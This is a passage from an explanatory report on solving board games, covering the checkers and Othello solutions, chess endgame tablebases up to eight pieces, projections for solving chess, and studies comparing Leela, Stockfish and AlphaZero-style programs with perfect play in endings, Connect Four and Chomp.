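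Takizawa's totals help explain why progress was this slow. If searching 60 moves to the end takes 1.5 × 10^18 positions, the work roughly doubles with each extra move, even though a player has about ten legal moves on average. Doubling the computer's speed therefore extends perfect play by about one move. By this rough estimate, going from 14 moves to 36 took about 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in effective computing power. Some of that increase came from better programming, and the two programs may not have had the same amount of time.

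### Faster machines, better methods and forced captures

The checkers project provides the best measure of what faster machines contributed, because the team computed the same database twice. The database contains the 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. In 2007 the team reported that the first computation, begun in 1989, took seven years and the second, in 2001, took one month. But Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier said that the first finished in 1993, and the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* gives 1994. Depending on which date is right, the second computation was about 50 to 80 times as fast.

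Most of that gain probably came from hardware. The later programs were updated versions of code the team had left untouched since 1993, and the early machines were very limited. Schaeffer and colleagues recall that 32 MB was a lot of memory in the early 1990s. But the times are calendar times, so they also depend on how many computers the team could use. At the peak in 1992, it had more than 200 processors running at once.

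ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* also equates the 16-processor machine that ran the team's playing program in 1994 with a single 2.4 GHz Pentium, a common processor by 2003. This is only a rough guide, since 2.4 GHz is the sum of the clock speeds of sixteen 150 MHz processors.

Hardware also determined when the team could solve checkers. Its first attempt, in 1997, failed. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Schaeffer returned to the problem because faster computers and larger memories had made a solution feasible. By 2005 he thought computing resources were the only remaining obstacle.

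Even so, forced captures and better methods saved much more work than faster machines did. Based on the team's optimistic estimate, even perfect alpha-beta search would have needed to examine about 8^35 positions, or 4 × 10^31, if all 70 moves had offered eight choices. Treating 23 of those moves as forced captures reduces the number by a factor of more than ten billion, to about 10^21. The database then reduced the search by another factor of ten million, to about 10^14. The two savings are connected, since captures also bring play into the database so soon. Without these savings, a computer 80 times as fast would have made little difference.

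The contributions of search methods and computing power are harder to separate in Othello. Takizawa thinks his search methods explain why he needed to search far fewer positions than Allis had predicted in 1994, while Fortnow credits massive computing power together with alpha-beta pruning. Search methods and computing power were both necessary, because Takizawa's program still searched about 15,000 times as many positions as the checkers team did.

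The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how much computation a weak solution takes. Allen's program checked about one position for every 750 in Connect Four. The ratio was one to five million for the forward search in checkers and one to several billion for Othello. These ratios are only roughly comparable, since a search may visit the same position more than once and some programs do more work per position than others. They weaken the argument that a game with vastly more positions must be out of reach, although the total work still rose steeply from each game to the next.

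| Solution | Positions in the game | Positions searched or stored | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, weak (1988) | 4.5 × 10^12 | about 6 × 10^9 searched by Allen; about 5 × 10^5 stored by Allis | about 350 processor-hours for Allis's winning lines |
| Connect Four, strong (Böck, 2025) | 4.5 × 10^12 | all of them, in 89.6 GB | 47 hours on one core |
| Checkers, weak (2007) | 5 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^13 stored in the database; about 10^14 searched | very roughly 55 computer-years for the forward search, plus the database |
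| Othello, weak (Takizawa, 2023) | about 10^28 | about 1.5 × 10^18 searched | about 1,300 core-years at 3 GHz |

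## Chess endgame tablebases, one piece at a time

The checkers team could search from the starting position down to a database of solved endings. Nobody can do this in chess, because players don't have to capture, unlike in checkers, and the complete tables stop at seven pieces, so 25 of the 32 pieces would have to leave the board first. Programmers have instead started with the smallest endings and added pieces. Each endgame tablebase is a strong solution of every position with a given number of pieces, counting kings and pawns, and it depends on the smaller tables. The series therefore shows how much more computation each extra piece requires.

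### From five pieces to seven

Ronald de Man's Syzygy tablebases are the easiest to compare because every set stores the same two values, the result and the distance to zeroing. The table's position counts come from Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*, which counts positions as one if they differ only by reflection or by swapping the colours. Kryukov's test of legality is simple, so some of the counted positions could never arise in a real game.

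| Pieces | Positions | Growth over one piece fewer | Syzygy set completed | Storage | Growth in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 207 times | 2013 | 0.98 GB | 228 times |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 146 times | 2013 | 160 GB | 164 times |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 112 times | 2018 | 18.4 TB | 115 times |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 90 times | incomplete | 1,500 to 2,000 TB (estimate) | 80 to 110 times |

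Other programmers had finished most of these endings earlier. Complete tables for up to six pieces existed by 2005, and in 2012 a team at Moscow State University used the Lomonosov supercomputer to solve seven-piece endings, except those with a bare king against six pieces. The Lomonosov tables record the distance to mate and take up about 140 TB. Bojun Guo then used de Man's program to produce the first complete seven-piece set. Revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that this took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 threads and more than 1 TB of memory. The set uses only about 0.35 bits per position.

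De Man's format thus reduced storage to less than a seventh, which is equivalent to about three doublings of disk capacity, but adding one more piece requires almost seven doublings.

The growth factor falls as pieces are added, for two reasons. The number of combinations of pieces rises from 110 with five pieces to 365 with six, 1,001 with seven and 2,520 with eight, a smaller multiple at each step. The average number of positions per combination also grows by a smaller factor each time, first 44, then 41, then 36. A new piece has nearly 60 empty squares available, but larger endings more often contain identical pieces, and swapping two white knights does not create a new position.

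This decline has to continue, because if every piece after the eighth multiplied the total by 90, chess would have more than 10^63 positions, compared with Tromp's estimate of 4.8 × 10^44. His estimate implies an average factor of about 15 for each of the remaining 24 pieces. The complete eight-piece set would cover roughly one position in 10^28.

### Eight pieces

Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has worked on tablebases for over twenty years, has solved a large part of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice. The free chess site Lichess now offers these tables online and describes them in *Op1*. They take up 63 TiB. Neither Bourzutschky nor his collaborator Niklas Fiekas had fibre internet at home, so the files crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives.

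The tables cover positions with at least one "opposing pair", a white pawn and a black pawn that block each other on the same file, such as a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7. Neither can promote unless a player makes a capture.

This condition avoids the main difficulty of endings with pawns. When a pawn promotes, the position becomes a different eight-piece ending, which the program must already have solved. For king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, it would need 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to eight, but some of the values would be wrong, because occasionally the only good move is to promote to a rook, bishop or knight.

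Bourzutschky began with endings in which the opposing pair were the only pawns. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position, whose value is known. He then added other pawns one at a time. When an added pawn promotes, the opposing pair stays on the board, so the result is a position he had already solved.

The eight-piece tables for positions with an opposing pair of pawns hold about 5 × 10^14 positions, only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions. But about half of the eight-piece endings that players and programs actually reach have such a pair, because a game starts with eight of them and at least one tends to survive. These tables therefore give a player about half the practical benefit of a full eight-piece tablebase, though they are hardly larger than the seven-piece set. The same approach works for some nine-piece positions with two opposing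 pairs, and Bourzutschky and Fiekas have solved those with no other pawns.

Lichess considers the full eight-piece set "not on the horizon". In May 2026 de Man, who posts as syzygy, announced in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* a program that could in principle compute the set on ordinary hardware, though he did not expect it to be finished before the end of 2030. The program keeps most of its work on disk and needs at most 128 GB of memory, whereas in 2020 he had thought a server would need 64 TB.

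By 1 June 2026 he had finished three tables, all for endings that rarely occur, such as four knights against two rooks. That table took less than six hours, but its repeated pieces make it about 48 times smaller than some others. From this he estimated 12.5 days for each of the largest endings without pawns, and about a month for each of the largest with one pawn. At a month each, the 792 combinations with exactly one pawn would alone take one machine 66 years.

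Many machines could share the work, since all 868 combinations without pawns can run at the same time, followed by those with one pawn, then two, and so on. One forum member guessed that a cluster of 100 machines could finish within a year for hundreds of thousands of dollars. De Man thought the real problem was who would store the 2,000 TB. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the programmer Urban Koistinen (2026) replied that he could afford to, and that he planned to attempt the computation himself that summer. De Man called Koistinen's initial estimate of five hours per table far too optimistic.

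So the date of the eight-piece set depends mostly on whether somebody pays for it. Its accuracy is a separate matter. De Man's figures for four knights against two rooks matched Bourzutschky's. For five knights against a queen, both counted the same number of legal positions, but Bourzutschky counted 459 more wins with White to move, out of almost 100 billion. De Man had not found the cause when he reported the difference. At least one of the two tables is therefore not yet a correct solution, though an error of this size would hardly affect anyone's play.

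### What experts had missed

The tables contain forced wins far longer than expected. ChessBase (2022) lists the records, some by distance to mate and others by distance to conversion. Distance to mate is the number of moves until checkmate. Distance to conversion is the number of moves until checkmate or a capture or promotion that keeps the win, whichever comes first.

| Pieces | Longest known win, to conversion | Longest known win, to mate |
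|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 moves | 115 moves |
| 6 | 243 moves | 262 moves |
| 7 | 517 moves | 549 moves |
| 8 | 584 moves | not known |

Bourzutschky prefers the distance to conversion because a few preliminary moves can inflate the distance to mate. In the 549-move record, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult ending begins only then.

The record for the longest win roughly doubled from five pieces to six and again from six to seven, so people expected a win of over 1,000 moves with eight. Bourzutschky examined all the eight-piece endings without pawns and found no win longer than 584 moves. A longer win with pawns may exist, but the doubling seems to have stopped at eight pieces.

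The moves in these wins follow no plan that people recognise. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner. Experts did well in some shorter endings, though. Early in the twentieth century Alexey Troitsky analysed how two knights can beat a pawn, and the tables confirmed much of his work.

In other endings, the accepted view was wrong. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defensive position in which they thought a knight could hold out against two bishops. The tables show that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. Players had also thought that queen and bishop against two rooks was a draw, but the queen and bishop normally win.

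Lichess gives examples from top-level games:

- Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that White could have won. Finding the win is hard even with a chess program.
- Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky reached an ending in 2000 that players would normally expect to be drawn, but in this particular position White had a win.
- In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move at move 66. It took analysts about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the new tables confirm it.
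- Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson drew a nine-piece ending in 2023 that was a win for White.

These games show that an error that changes the outcome can go unnoticed by strong players and in decades of published analysis. Lichess chose the games because they are interesting, so they don't show how often grandmasters make mistakes.

### The fifty-move rule

Most of the record wins would be draws in a tournament, because the opponent could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule long before the first capture. Programmers call a win that the rule prevents a "cursed win".

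The tables led FIDE to change the fifty-move rule for a time. It had already allowed extra moves in some endings, and in 1988 it set a limit of 75 for several in which the tables contained wins that took more than fifty, including two bishops against a knight. It dropped the exceptions in 1992. Since 2014, players in international correspondence chess have been able to claim a tablebase win regardless of the fifty-move rule, at first with six pieces and since 2020 with seven. The same position can therefore be a win by correspondence and a draw over the board, and perfect play differs between the two.

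Kryukov points out that, under the rule, a full description of a position would include the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, so a complete table would need many entries for each arrangement of pieces. Storing the distance to zeroing avoids this, since a program can add that distance to the count and check whether the total is within the limit.

Cursed wins can be rare even in endings that have them. With five knights against a queen and White to move, de Man found about 15 million cursed wins among almost 100 billion wins, or one in 6,700. This ending is very one-sided, and the proportion may be much higher in endings where wins take longer.

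### Projecting to all of chess

The checkers solution is a starting point for estimating the work needed to solve full chess. "Checkers Is Solved" puts the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50. The calculation below assumes 10^44, which is close to Tromp's estimate.

Suppose first that the work grows in proportion to the number of positions. Checkers has 5 × 10^20, so chess would take

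10^44 / (5 × 10^20) = 2 × 10^23

times as much work. Since 2^77 is about 1.5 × 10^23, this is roughly 77 doublings of computing power. At two years per doubling, it comes to about 155 years from the checkers solution of 2007.

But the checkers team searched only about 10^14 positions, which is the total number of positions raised to the power 0.676. If the same power applied to chess, the search would cover

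(10^44)^0.676 ≈ 6 × 10^29

positions. That is about 6 × 10^15 times the checkers search, or 52 doublings, which would take about 105 years. The answer changes a good deal over the range in the checkers paper:

| Positions in chess | Work proportional to positions | Work growing as in checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^40 | 64 doublings, 128 years | 43 doublings, 87 years |
| 10^44 | 77 doublings, 155 years | 52 doublings, 105 years |
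| 10^50 | 97 doublings, 195 years | 66 doublings, 132 years |

None of these is a forecast. The second method assumes that a relationship found in one game holds generally. Allen's search of Connect Four corresponds to a power of 0.77 instead of 0.676, which would raise the estimate for chess to about 10^34 positions, more than ten thousand times the original figure.

Takizawa solved Othello after checkers was solved, so Othello can test the method. For its 10^28 positions, the checkers power gives a predicted search of about 9 × 10^18. Takizawa needed 1.5 × 10^18, so the prediction was six times too high, which is quite good for such a crude method. The predicted date was much less accurate. The predicted search is about 16 doublings larger than the one for checkers, which at two years per doubling would have put the solution around 2040. It came in 2023, partly because Takizawa had a supercomputer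 and the checkers team did not. Projecting a date therefore requires predicting budgets as well as the speed of machines.

Chess also lacks the forced captures and the large endgame database that kept the checkers search small. The checkers database covered one in 13 million of the game's positions. A chess database with the same share would hold about 8 × 10^36 positions, 200 billion billion times as many as the complete eight-piece set.

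A table of every position, which would be a strong solution, runs into physical limits. At Syzygy's 0.35 bits per position, 10^44 positions take 3.5 × 10^43 bits. Even at one bit per atom, storing them would require a cube of silicon almost 90 kilometres wide. A conventional computer at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase a bit, so erasing one bit per position would use as much energy as the world now consumes in several centuries. There is no good reason to expect computing power to keep doubling every two years until such a table is feasible.

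These limits matter much less for a weak solution, which might need only a tiny fraction of the positions. In 1965 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that physical limits prevent any computer from examining the entire tree of chess games. This seems right, but a solver using alpha-beta search and stored results doesn't need to do that. New algorithms could shorten the projection, though nobody can estimate in advance by how much. Schaeffer thought that even attempting chess would require a breakthrough such as quantum computing, but he added that he had learned from checkers never to underestimate advances in technology.

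### Boards of any size

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To apply it to a game, mathematicians generalise the game to an n × n board with more pieces and ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for chess. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

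EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in their size. "Complete" means that the game is as hard as anything in the class, because an efficient procedure can translate every other problem in EXPTIME into a position of the game. Some problems in the class provably cannot be solved in time bounded by a fixed power of their size n, such as n^10. Generalised chess cannot be either, because if it could, translating those problems into chess would solve them quickly too. Unlike many results about hard problems, this result does not depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP are different.

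The theorem describes how the time grows as n increases without limit, but ordinary chess has a single board size. A finite table could hold the answer to every question about the 8 × 8 board, and looking one up counts as constant time in complexity theory. The theorem does not establish how large that table is or how long it would take to compute.

The theorem is also about the worst case. The proofs build elaborate positions on huge boards in which the pieces' moves simulate a computation, and a game's starting position may be much easier to solve. In Hex, for example, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is also believed to be very hard, but Nash's argument shows that the first player wins from the empty board at every size. Nobody has found such an argument for chess, but the theorem does not rule one out.

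The difficulty also depends on the details of the rules. Robson's result for Go assumes a rule that forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone. Under Tromp and Farnebäck's rules, which forbid repeating any earlier position, the exact difficulty is still unknown. The chess proof leaves out the fifty-move rule. If a similar rule limits the length of a game to a fixed power of n, the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE needs exponential time.

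Generalised Othello is also in PSPACE, because each move fills a square and the game must end when the board is full. In theory, Othello is therefore no harder than checkers and may well be easier, but on the ordinary 8 × 8 boards it took far more searching to solve.

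## How close strong programs come to perfect play

Researchers have compared heuristic programs with perfect play in awari, small chess endings, Connect Four and Chomp. Error rates range from one in about 230,000 decisions to more than one in two. Some of the programs were much stronger than others, but the studies also defined errors differently and tested different kinds of position.

### Four measures of the gap

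The studies use four measures of the optimality gap:

- The rate of outcome-changing errors is their share of all decisions. A slow win counts as correct.
- Agreement with a solver is the share of moves that are among the solver's best. This is stricter when the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, or large margins above small ones.
- Value lost per move is the average amount a player gives away, such as the number of stones in awari. Chess has only three exact values, so researchers who want a finer scale use centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which come from a program's own estimates and prove nothing.
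- Points lost per game is the difference between the result that perfect play would secure and the program's average result against a perfect opponent.

A small error rate adds up over a game. If a player has a chance e of making an outcome-changing error at each decision, and the errors are independent, the chance of making none in n decisions is (1 − e)^n. The table uses n = 40. The conversion to points assumes that the game is a draw with perfect play and that the opponent never makes a mistake, so a single error loses the game.

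| Error rate per decision | Chance of no error in 40 decisions | Average score against a perfect opponent | Elo points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 0.33 | about 120 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.48 | about 14 |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 0.498 | about 1 |

In a game that is a draw with perfect play, even a perfect player gets only half a point from an opponent who makes no mistakes, so there is little room on the Elo scale above a strong program. A player who makes a losing mistake in one game out of three would be only about 120 Elo points below perfection, roughly AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in 2017.

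The formula is only a rough guide. Errors tend to cluster in difficult stretches of play, so for the same average error rate, more games will have no errors and some will have several. Also, a decision counts towards n only if at least one legal move would worsen the player's result, which excludes positions where every legal move draws.

Match results can show that programs play imperfectly even when a game hasn't been solved. In a talk on *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), the researchers point out that when strong programs play themselves, both White and Black win games. Two perfect players would get the same result every time, so some of these games must contain errors.

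The same reasoning gives a minimum number of games with an outcome-changing error in AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish, which had 28 decisive games and 72 draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, all the decisive games contained such an error, and if one side has a forced win, all the draws did. So at least 28 games contained one, and the true number could be much higher because two errors in the same game can cancel out.

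### Awari

In *Awari Is Solved* (2002), Romein and Bal used their solution of awari to check eight games that two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. Marvin had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had expected both programs to play almost perfectly. Some of the mistakes were in the programs' prepared openings, as early as the third move.

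A wrong move here is one that leads to fewer captured stones than the best move would, so it may not change who wins. In the first game, all five wrong moves changed the theoretical result. They turned a draw into a win for Marvin, then back into a draw, then into a win for Softwari, then into a draw again, and finally into a win for Marvin. In the second game, the last six wrong moves changed only the margin, because Marvin was already losing.

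On average, Marvin gave away 0.27 stones per move and Softwari 0.25. Romein and Bal estimated that at this rate either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21. Perfect play secures 24 stones, so each program would finish about one eighth short. That shortfall would be enough to turn a draw into a loss, the worst possible result.

Neither program could detect the other's mistakes reliably enough to exploit them. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the last game and still won both the game and the tournament. Without the database, the close score of 4.5 to 3.5 would have been consistent with both programs playing almost perfectly.

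The games stopped when 34 or fewer stones remained, because both programs had complete databases for those positions. The percentages therefore leave out the part of the game that the programs played best, and the share of correct moves would have been higher over whole games.

### Leela Chess Zero in small endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design, on three types of ending with three pieces and six types with four. They generated every distinct legal position, kept those where the choice of move affected the result, and had Leela choose one move in each. A move counted as an error only if it changed the result, so Leela did not have to find the fastest win.

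The study compared two versions of Leela's network. The strong one was rated 3062, based on games between versions of the program. The weak one, from early in training, was somewhat smaller and was rated 1717. Each network played without search, using only its policy, and then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations per move.

With the strong network, 400 simulations were enough to play all the three-piece endings without error. The table totals the errors across 20.6 million positions in the four-piece endings. The counts come from Haque's master's thesis (2021), which has the same title as the paper.

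| Simulations per move | Errors, weak network | Error rate | Errors, strong network | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,061,880 | 10.0% | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| 400 | 171,936 | 0.83% | 714 | 0.0035% |
| 800 | 115,659 | 0.56% | 249 | 0.0012% |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 0.39% | 89 | 0.0004% |

Training and search both greatly reduced errors. The strong network without search made fewer errors in total than the weak network with 1,600 simulations. Search also removed a larger share of the strong network's errors, presumably because better estimates direct the search to better moves.

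In queen against rook, the strong network's errors fell from 4,011 without search to 46 with 400 simulations, 18 with 800 and one with 1,600. Endings with a pawn on each side were harder. In won positions from those endings, the error rate was 0.439% without search, 0.0102% with 400 simulations and 0.00146% with 1,600.

Some error rates in the paper's table rise with more search, but nearly all of these increases are printing mistakes. For won positions with a pawn against a rook, the table gives 0.202% without search and 0.411% with 400 simulations. The second figure can't be right, because most of the 5.5 million positions in this ending are wins, so it would mean well over 10,000 errors. The paper counts only 196 for wins and draws together.

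The figures in that row seem to be in the wrong order. Read as pairs of win and draw rates for each level of search, they reproduce the error totals of 13,227, 196, 73 and 26. The rate for won positions then falls from 0.202% to 0.00325%, and 0.411% is the rate for drawn positions without search. A misplaced digit causes another apparent rise in the row for a pawn against a queen. The logarithm of that figure, also given in the thesis, shows that the figure should be about a tenth as large.

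The number of errors did rise slightly in one case. In about 1.1 million drawn positions with a queen on each side, Leela made six errors with 400 simulations, nine with 800 and six again with 1,600.

### When search makes a move worse

The totals don't show that in some positions, Leela's policy network chose a correct move and the search replaced it with a wrong one. In one example, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares. Both pawns then promote, and White wins the new black queen with a series of checks. The policy network chose the pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws.

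The search failed because Leela's estimates were wrong for most of the winning line. The network rated the early positions as close to a draw, and rated the line as winning only after the pawns had promoted. As the number of simulations grows, the average of these estimates matters more and the policy network's initial output matters less. The search therefore stayed with the king move until it reached positions that the network evaluated correctly, and switched to the pawn move at around 2,700 simulations.

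In a five-piece position that Haque examined, the search was right for its first 36 simulations and then wrong until it had run more than 80,000. More search eventually corrected the error in each case she followed to the end, but someone who tested only a few simulation counts could have concluded that it never would.

These failures occurred in positions where the result was many moves away. Haque and colleagues measured this distance as "decision depth". For a won position, it is the distance to mate, counting each player's moves separately. For a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after a losing move. In queen against rook, the policy network made some errors even at low depths, but with 400 simulations, errors remained only at higher depths.

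### A fifth piece

Haque repeated the test for king, queen and rook against king and queen, using a random 1% sample of the positions. The sample included 830,716 positions in which Leela could make a mistake.

| Simulations per move | Four-piece endings | Five-piece ending | Five-piece wins | Five-piece draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | 1.86% | 1.14% | 5.19% |
| 400 | 0.0034% | 0.086% | 0.040% | 0.297% |
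| 800 | 0.0012% | 0.052% | 0.025% | 0.170% |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.028% | 0.011% | 0.105% |

With 1,600 simulations, Leela's error rate in this five-piece ending was about 65 times as high as in the four-piece endings. That increase is a poor guide to endings with six or seven pieces, because Haque picked this ending partly for its difficulty. An easy five-piece ending might show almost no increase. If every decision in a game were like those in the sample, Leela would make 40 decisions without error 47% of the time with no search and 99% of the time with 1,600 simulations.

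The searches in these tests were also very small. Haque's computer needed 30 days to test the ending with a queen on each side at all four settings, so larger searches would have taken too long. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about five million positions per move, about 3,000 times as many as in these tests. A program playing under tournament conditions would probably make far fewer errors in these endings than the tests show, and with access to a tablebase it could avoid them entirely.

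In their talk, Haque, Husna and colleagues say clearly that AlphaZero-type programs are not close to perfect play, citing these endings and a similar test on Go endgames. That seems too harsh for the four-piece endings. Leela makes mistakes there, but 89 errors in 20.6 million decisions is close to perfect by most standards. Their case is stronger for the harder positions, and nobody can check the much larger part of chess that comes before the endgame.

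### Stockfish, and the engines since

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with a later version of Leela on 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made errors that changed the outcome in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Stockfish did better in most of the three-piece and five-piece endings, and Leela in most of the four-piece ones.

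Neither program was playing at full strength. The researchers set both to an Elo rating of about 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed, to make them comparable. They also ran most of the tests without search, which is a strange way to use Stockfish. AlphaZero's network proposes moves, but Stockfish's only evaluates positions, and it is deliberately small and fast so that the program can search very many of them. The comparison therefore reflects the two networks more than the programs people use.

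They added a search of 400 positions only for the four sets where the two programs had differed most. Both then made far fewer errors, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

Without search, Stockfish made some errors that a human player would rarely make. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, it failed to choose a winning move in only 0.26% of won positions, but the pawn was under attack in 87% of those failures, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly.

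These results are for older engines. *Zugwise* (2026), a study of how to digitise handwritten chess scoresheets, uses Stockfish 19. The closest recent test is in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which compares Stockfish 17's moves with the first move of the solution to each of 1,000 chess puzzles. This measures how often the program finds the intended move, not how often it makes an error that changes the outcome of a game. The newer engines are probably closer to perfect play than those of 2021 and 2023, but there seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 engine against endgame tablebases that would show by how much.

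### Connect Four

Connect Four is small enough for researchers to check complete games from the first move. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu compared programs trained by AlphaZero's method with a perfect solver. They trained their Connect Four program three times from different random starting points and recorded 60 games it played against itself. The program matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%, and every game contained at least one error.

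We would expect that last result from the match rate. A game lasted about 36 moves, counting both sides, and 0.785^36 is about one in 6,000. The first error usually came within the first two moves. In the printed sample game it was the first move, when the program started away from the centre column and turned a won game into a lost one.

The solver's scores depend on how quickly a player wins or loses, so a slower win or a quicker loss counts as an error. The 78.5% figure is therefore lower than the share of moves that preserved the result. In the printed game, eight of the 39 moves disagreed with the solver, but three of those changed only the speed of a win or loss. Judged by the result alone, the program played 87% of the moves correctly, compared with 79% under the stricter measure. The other five errors changed the outcome, so the stricter measure doesn't fully account for the program's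 poor play. One game isn't enough to estimate the share of result-preserving moves across all 60.

The scale of training matters more. Each program learned from 20 rounds of 700 games, or 14,000 in total. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, about 3,000 times as many. Connect Four is a much simpler game and should need fewer, but 14,000 is still modest. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search or the size of the network, and they tested only the final version from each training run. Their result shows that AlphaZero's method does not quickly lead to perfect play in Connect Four, but it leaves open whether the method would succeed with more training.

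One suggested reason why progress may be slow is that AlphaZero's network learns to estimate a position's value from the result of the game, which can be misleading when the players make mistakes. The solver classified 814 positions as lost for the player about to move, but that player went on to win in 117 of them because the opponent failed to take advantage. A network trained on games like these would learn to rate such positions as good.

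### Chomp, and training with a solver

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid, which removes that square and all those below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. An argument much like Nash's for Hex shows that the first player can always force a win on a board with more than one square, but no one knows a general rule for finding the winning move.

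Square boards are an exception. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top left corner, which leaves only the top row and the left column. The first player then copies each of the opponent's moves, answering a move in the row with the same move in the column and vice versa. In the sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the program played this way and made no mistakes.

The network did badly on slightly different boards. On a 9 × 10 board it chose a winning move in 60.9% of the positions that had one, and on a 10 × 11 board in 47.4%. It got the first move wrong in all 60 games on each board. The Chomp solver records only whether a position is won or lost, not how quickly, so every error counted here turned a win into a loss. Giving the network the last few positions as well as the current one did not help.

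Kong and colleagues then changed the training but not the search, adding a penalty when the network gave too little probability to the moves the solver rated best. The table shows how often the programs matched the solver in complete games and in small samples of positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Complete games | Error-free games | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
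| Connect Four | with solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | with solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | with solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

Both versions used the same number of training games and the same amount of search, so in Chomp much of the shortfall came from the training data. The same network could represent far better play. In Connect Four the solver helped less, and every game still contained an error.

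The oddest result came from the 10 × 11 board, where the program won all 60 games without a mistake but chose a wrong move in six of 35 random positions. It had learned to win from the starting position against the replies it met. This is a little like a weak solution, but without a proof that the strategy works against every reply. The program was playing against itself, so a different opponent might have found a reply it could not answer.

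This kind of training also needs a solver. It can show that a network is capable of better play in a solved game, but it cannot be used for full chess or any other problem whose best answers nobody knows.

### Which positions to test

A program's error rate can vary greatly with the positions tested, partly because some positions leave no room for error. Sadmine and colleagues included 52,234 positions with a king and bishop against a king. These are draws whatever either side plays, so neither program could make a mistake in them. Haque and colleagues removed positions like these, so their error rates are higher than they would be for all legal positions.

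A program's overall error rate also depends on the mix of wins and draws. In queen against rook, Leela's strong network without search made errors in 0.15% of the won positions and 2.01% of the drawn ones. The overall rate was only 0.25% because there were few draws. If half the positions had been draws, the overall rate would have been about 1.1%.

Error rates can differ between studies even for the same type of ending. In queen against rook, Leela's error rate without search was about 1% in the 2023 study, four times as high as in the 2021 study, although the 2023 study used a newer version of Leela and did not filter out positions with only one possible result. The studies used different settings and sets of positions, so the comparison does not show that Leela had become worse.

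A random legal position may also be very different from those in a program's training. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested an AlphaZero program on every legal position in tic-tac-toe. The program soon learned to play complete games perfectly, so a test of complete games would have missed its weaknesses. Its value estimates were poor for positions it had rarely or never visited, and sometimes its policy network chose a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, reports that search can hide such weaknesses in AlphaZero's networks.

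Programs sometimes do better in their own games than in random positions, and sometimes worse. The standard Connect Four program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games and 59% in random positions. The solver-trained Chomp program did slightly better in random positions on the 9 × 10 board than in its own games. Each test used only 34 to 56 random positions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

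It is hard to say whether random chess endings make programs look better or worse than they are in real play. Many random positions are strange, and programs may make errors in them that would never matter in a game. Many others are easy because one side can win a piece at once, whereas two strong players tend to reach balanced positions where the right move is harder to find. Even a very low average error rate gives little protection against an opponent who knows a program's weaknesses and can aim for the positions where it goes wrong.

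## How much each doubling of compute adds

The second premise of the argument from games is that compute improves play at a predictable rate. Programmers usually express this rate as the number of Elo points a program gains when its compute doubles. In most experiments, this number stays roughly constant or falls slowly as compute grows.

### Equal gains at multiplying cost

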